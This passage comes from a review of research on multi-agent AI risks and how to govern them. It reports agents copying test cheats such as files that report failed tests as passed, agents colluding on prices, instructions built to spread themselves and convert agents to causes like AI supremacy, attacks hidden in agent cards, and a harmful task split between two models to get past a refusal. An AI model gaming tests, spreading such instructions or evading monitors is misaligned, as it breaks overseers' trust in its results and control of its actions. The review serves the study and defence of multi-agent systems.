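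Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, one warning in the chat lowered cheating from 64% to 21% when the cheat had no label. With one cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the cheat was already accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

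About a third of the submissions in the network experiment were for the second problem, and none of those 3,055 was a cheat. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one model working on one problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Different models copy different cheats

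Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until these learned to cheat on programming tests. They then showed other models ten passing programs that the cheating models had written for earlier tasks, and had them write their own code for a new task.

One trick added a file that reported failed tests as passed, and the other ended the tests early. For tasks that a model failed at first, the last column of the table shows how often it cheated after seeing the error messages.

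| Model | False-report file | Ending tests early | False-report file, after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models copied the cheat readily and the one Claude model refused. In this study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all until it had failed. The studies used different versions of the models, but the type of cheat probably matters too. The false-report file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while Vaid's cheat plainly broke a stated rule. Low copying can also mean that a model can't reproduce the trick. That may explain why many smaller models scored near zero in this study, but not why Claude Opus 5.5 refused in Vaid's, since it identified the faulty test every time.

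Hu and colleagues give another condition for growth, which takes account of honest successes. If each agent reads *k* passing programs, cheating grows from a small start when

*kθ*/*u* > 1.

Here *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the *k* programs, and *u* is its chance of solving the task honestly when it sees none. Suppose agents read five programs and *θ* is 0.1. If they can solve 90% of the tasks honestly, the result is 0.56 and cheating fades, because honest solutions replace the cheats. If they can solve only 30%, the result is 1.67 and cheating grows.

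On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains of agents after the agent that first cheated had left. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents justified the early-ending trick more often and more persuasively as they passed it along. Their version was much more likely to lead another agent to cheat than the original. Among tasks that Qwen3-235B had initially failed, it cheated on 16% after seeing the original code and on 79% after seeing the sixth Gemini agent's code.

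Cheating can also earn an agent more work. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it, because its record showed more passes. A peer-to-peer network that routes tasks by past success could also favor cheaters. Code review let fewer cheats through, but reviewers also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

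### Following a majority

Agents can also adopt an answer because many peers gave it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models to fill a gap in a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing other participants choose a less favoured word. When the model sometimes chose that word on its own, seeing one participant choose it raised the word's share of the model's answers by an average of 22 percentage points, and seeing ten raised it by 49. The effect levelled off at about five participants. If each participant independently had a 22% chance of changing the answer, five would change it 71% of the time, which is well above the 49-point rise measured with ten. The cascade models therefore probably overstate the effect of extra neighbours.

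With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points with Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so even the model that never copied a cheat followed its peers on a harmless choice of words. No model shifted much when its peers chose a word that gave the sentence a very different meaning.

Whether a model adopts an error also depends on who its peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they were from the model's own group and 7.6% when they were from another. Even meaningless labels such as "blue" and "green" had an effect. Asking models to reason first halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7%.

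A correct objection didn't always help. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and one member of the other group gave the right answer. This result contrasts with Vaid's warnings, which explained the error instead of only giving a different answer.

More connections between agents can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups with more links produced more high-confidence wrong answers, and so did agents that gave less weight to their own judgement.

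A group may also keep an opinion after the agents that introduced it have left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked nine models to choose between two opinions, A and B, after seeing what everyone else in the group had chosen. The probability of choosing A closely followed

½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where *m* is the share of the group choosing A minus the share choosing B, *β* is the pull of the majority and *h* is the model's own preference for A. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group has chosen B, it chooses A only 6% of the time, so the group stays with B although every member leans towards A.

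De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that always chose the same opinion. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed. On another question, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 such agents had been added and removed. They call the changed state misaligned, meaning only that it goes against the group's own preference, not that the opinion is wrong.

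### Instructions meant to spread

An attacker can exploit the same habits. *From Spark to Fire* tested attacks that insert a false claim into a team's messages. The claim rarely reached the final result on its own, but when it appeared to have official approval, the attack succeeded in at least 85% of runs on each type of task in five of the six frameworks. As with Vaid's labels, apparent approval made agents much more likely to adopt what they read.

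Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied instructions that include a command to pass them on to other agents. They used another model to rewrite the instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best, and then gave one of six programming agents a cause to promote. They counted an agent as converted if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file.

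Whale welfare, a harmless cause, generally spread better than harmful causes such as AI supremacy over people. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to convert.

The instructions often spread no further than one step. When the first agent could reach only one peer, that peer usually did not convert the others. In the simple model, the first agent may convert several neighbours because spreading the cause is its only task, while *kp* is below 1 for the agents it converts. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger "real but currently limited".

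Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. In a company's network, one person can add the warning to every agent, but each owner of the ten report-writers would have to add it separately. An agent whose owner forgot could still pass the ideas on.

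## Who can oversee, stop or answer for such a network

The difficulty of getting ten owners to add the same warning supports a wider argument that peer-to-peer networks are hard to govern. To oversee a system, people need a point where they can monitor it, a way to stop it, and someone to hold responsible for harm. A peer-to-peer network has no orchestrator to monitor or switch off, and if its agents belong to different people, nobody is responsible for the whole network.

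Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues largely accept this argument in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). They point out that regulators usually certify one model, hold one company liable and audit one chain of decisions, whereas a network can do harm even if each agent is safe on its own. By contrast, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one equally capable system, because people can regulate the interactions between agents but can't easily read a model's internal reasoning.

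### Somewhere to look

Most of today's networks are partly centralised. All Moltbook posts go through one website, and a single facilitator handles most x402 payments on Base. Model providers receive the prompts, and companies that rent out computers know which customers are using them.

But each of these centres reveals only part of what is happening. As Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note, a model provider can't see what happens to its model's output elsewhere, and the owner of a few agents can't see inside anyone else's. They cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model did the hard but harmless steps, so its provider would have seen only harmless requests. The weaker model did the easy but harmful ones, and together they did damage that neither could have done alone.

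Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, which would record their decisions in a log that nobody can alter and connect to the outside world through monitored gateways. The agents' dealings would be visible because of the market's design, not because there are many agents instead of one. An open network has no such log, so their claim that networks are easier to govern applies mainly to networks that already have some central oversight.

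Even a complete log may be too long for people to read. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), the management writer Tom Davenport estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and argues for outlawing large swarms. Such a ban might restrain a company that runs 10,000 agents, but if the limit applied to each owner, a thousand owners with nine agents each could still form a network of 9,000.

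### Someone to answer for the harm

Every agent has an owner, but the owner may not be legally liable for what the agent does. Courts often hold people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that if neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. There is also little case law on what people should expect of an agent.

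This is harder with several agents. Suppose the report uses the wrong exchange rate in both Ben's chapter and Chloe's, and the client overpays a supplier by $10,000. Either mistake alone would have caused the overpayment, so Ben can say that his agent made no difference, and Chloe can say the same.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the responsibility. It adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much harm each one adds. Whichever mistake comes first adds $10,000 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so Ben and Chloe are responsible for $5,000 each. But somebody has to know what would have happened without each mistake, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that dishonest agents can hide their part in the harm.

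Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability, an existing legal rule, could help. Under it, the client could collect the full $10,000 from either Ben or Chloe, who could then claim a share from the other. If Chloe had disappeared, Ben would bear the loss instead of the client. The rule works only if the law already holds Ben and Chloe responsible for what their agents did.

Some harms may have no responsible person. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of an error that passes through many well-behaved agents, where no single act is close enough to the harm for a negligence claim. Pricing agents can collude without anyone intending it, and a product liability claim is difficult if every part worked as specified. The loss may also be spread so thinly that nobody has much reason to sue, as when 10,000 buyers each overpay by ten cents, for a total of $1,000. In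 *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes the general problem that each owner authorised their own agent's bargains, but nobody authorised the prices and terms that emerged from all of them.

Company law deals with a similar problem by holding the firm liable instead of working out each employee's share of the blame. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something like this for groups of agents. They draw on the philosopher Christian List, who discusses in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) the idea that a group can be an agent in its own right. But a court can make a firm pay because the firm has a registered address and money, which ten agents sharing a folder lack unless their owners set up a company.

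### A way to stop it

An owner can switch off one agent, but this doesn't stop work the agent has already passed on to others. If Ana's agent has asked Ben's to email the client, Ben's agent may still send the email after Ana's has stopped. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to keep track of delegated tasks, so that an overseer can stop them too.

Outsiders can try to stop the network through its partial centres, such as the companies whose models the agents run on. Suppose four of the ten agents run on one company's model, three on another's and three on a third's. If only the first two companies cut off access, the last three agents can still reach one another and carry on. Stopping all ten requires all three companies to act, and even that fails if an owner runs a freely available model on their own computer. Hammond and colleagues warn that such agents may be hard to restrain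 after release, particularly when their owners are in different countries.

Separate ownership makes a network harder to stop, but a single owner doesn't guarantee control, because that owner has to notice the problem in time. OpenAI owned every agent on the July message board, and about 700 of them still attacked another company.

### What a single ruler would risk

A central body that could watch and stop every agent would have great power and would be a point of failure, like the hub of a star network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that whoever runs the register of agents' identities might decide who can trade. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the safety system and disable it or use it as a weapon.

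Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will each control their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among institutions, as financial markets do. For example, one body might register owners, while another hears disputes and a third can pause trading.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) explain why well-behaved agents need institutions of this kind. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. Similarly, agents with good values may lose business to agents without them. Bariach and Law want people to put as much effort into the rules and incentives that agents share as into the values of each model.

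They use the term "unruly swarms" for groups whose behaviour nobody can predict from their members. A month earlier, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, had compared the July agents to a tribe and argued that "swarm" was the wrong word for them. A tribe has shared norms, ideals and institutions that hold it together over time, whereas each member of a swarm reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock.

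Whether a group is a swarm or a tribe matters to anyone trying to stop it. Morris notes that a few planted members can lead a swarm astray. A tribe's customs can outlast its members, as message-signing did on the July board, so switching off the agents may not be enough if newcomers can still read their messages. Morris goes too far in saying that the agents' logs show them "becoming conscious of themselves as a community", because the investigators warn that their evidence may overstate how well the agents coordinated. Agents also adopted mailboxes partly by copying one another, which fits Morris's description of a swarm.

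### Names tied to a person

Owners have little reason to build the needed institutions alone. Suppose one of ten owners pays $100 for a safety check that saves each of the ten $30. The group gains $200, but the owner who paid loses $70. For this reason, Hammond and Schroeder de Witt both expect owners to invest too little in safety.

Tomašev and colleagues propose starting with identity. Before an agent can join the market, its owner proves who they are and registers a public key for the agent in a central directory. A court can then find the person behind any message signed with that key. If the agent creates other agents, they are tied to the same owner.

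This assumes that the directory is honest, that peers refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and that the owner is within reach of a court and able to pay. Registering is also of little use until many others have done so, which makes the directory hard to get started. A name doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do, either. Ana's peers could confirm that an agent is hers without knowing whether she had allowed it to spend $500.

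No common system yet identifies who is behind an agent. The ERC-8004 registries give agents ID numbers, but owners can sell those numbers. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa acknowledges that the US government has no unified way to identify agents across its agencies. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, calls the question of who is behind an agent's purchase unresolved. According to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026), FIDO and others are building ways to verify agents and have people approve their actions.

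### Deposits and enforced penalties

An owner might also have to put down a deposit before an agent takes on risky work. Under Tomašev and colleagues' plan, a program holds the money, and an independent AI overseer decides whether the agent acted maliciously or carelessly. If so, the deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance fund.

The deposit must be larger the less often the overseer catches cheats. If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the deposit must be at least $2,000, since 0.25 × $2,000 = $500. But if the overseer also wrongly punishes one honest agent in a hundred, an honest agent loses an average of $20 per job and would have to turn down any job that earned it less than that.

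Markets are further along with escrow, which holds back the buyer's payment until somebody has checked the work. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol on the Virtuals platform in which a third agent evaluates the work before releasing the money. A dishonest evaluator could release payment for bad work. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for similar deals, was still a draft in early 2026. Its designers counted over $3 million in agent-to-agent trade without escrow or verification.

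The best evidence that penalties work comes from an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe. LLM agents in a simulated market chose how much to produce and colluded to keep prices high. Telling them not to collude had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when a program enforced a public list of permitted moves and penalties and logged every decision. Because that program was a central enforcer, the experiment doesn't show that peers could impose the penalties themselves.

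### Limits on exposure and speed

A cap on exposure, as in AgentValve, limits how much money can be at risk before somebody has checked the work. The cap should apply to each owner rather than each agent, because otherwise an owner can get round it by creating more agents. This again depends on knowing who owns each agent.

Tomašev and colleagues would also limit an agent's abilities. If monitors found an agent taking over a large share of the computing power or rapidly creating new agents, the market would isolate it and restrict its resources. They acknowledge that many of their proposals still need work.

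Insurance can cover losses that get past a cap, and insurers can refuse to cover unsafe agents. But agents that share a model may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer usually pays roughly $10,000 a year. If they always fail together, it pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 million.

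Slowing agents down gives people time to act. Suppose one agent has a false price, and the number of agents that have it doubles with each round of messages. After ten rounds, 1,024 agents have it. If the platform limits each agent to one message a minute instead of one a second, people have ten minutes to notice rather than ten seconds.

A circuit breaker slows or stops agents only when something looks wrong. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with a higher fee or a lower message limit for the agents involved, and pausing all non-essential activity if that fails. People would then have to find the cause before the market reopened. Financial markets already halt trading when prices move too sharply. Baronchelli gives the Flash Crash of May 2010 as an example of the danger. Automated trading helped send US markets plunging, and they largely recovered within about half an hour.

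Circuit breakers work only if trades pass through a central place. If agents can deal directly or switch platforms, pausing one platform may just move the problem elsewhere. Agents could also learn the threshold that triggers a pause and stay slightly below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep it secret.

A small fee on every message would discourage flooding without stopping the network completely. At a tenth of a cent each, a million messages would cost $1,000, while an ordinary agent that sent 50 would pay five cents. But the median payment in Anduin's x402 data was one cent, so even one message would add 10% to the cost of a typical purchase.

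### Testing agents in groups

Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They recommend testing groups in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to situations where mistakes matter more. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) similarly suggests that high-risk industries may require tests in a closed environment first.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peigné and colleagues tested seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. A malicious instruction given to one agent could spread to the others and cause an explosion. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. This rose to 90% when each agent was given a false memory of refusing such an instruction and warning its peers. The agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about as often as before.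 Testing one agent alone could not have measured how the instruction spread.

Groups are much harder to test thoroughly than single agents. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten agents from a hundred, and the results can depend on the size of the group, as with conventions. Companies would also have to let rivals test against their unreleased agents, which Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help arrange. Even then, tests can reveal a group's dangerous capabilities but can't rule them out.

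### What law and standards require

Very little of this is compulsory. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reviewed the main rules in a 2026 revision of their paper and found few that address groups of agents. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't mention risks from agents interacting, and its rules for general-purpose AI apply to the underlying models. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents does mention cascading errors and unintended coordination, but it is voluntary. General law still applies, so a careless owner may be liable, though the difficulties described above remain.

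In the United States, the standards agency NIST started a programme on AI agents in early 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST asked for comments on agents' security and identity and promised research and guidelines. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a blog post that sets no requirements. Flanagan (2026) found in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that other standards bodies are working on separate parts of the problem, with less duplication than one might expect.

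Two widely used standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find one another and delegate work. Since June 2025, MCP has required a standard login method, though not every implementation complies. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to log in. Agents tend to trust these cards, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that neither standard sets enforceable limits on what agents do or requires records good enough for an audit.

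For now, owners who want stronger rules have to write them into a contract. The ten report-writers could agree that each owner answers for their own agent, pays a deposit and keeps a log, and that any three owners can pause the project. A client could insist on joint liability before buying the report. But the contract would bind only those who signed it, so the ten would still need a way to keep strangers' agents out of the folder.
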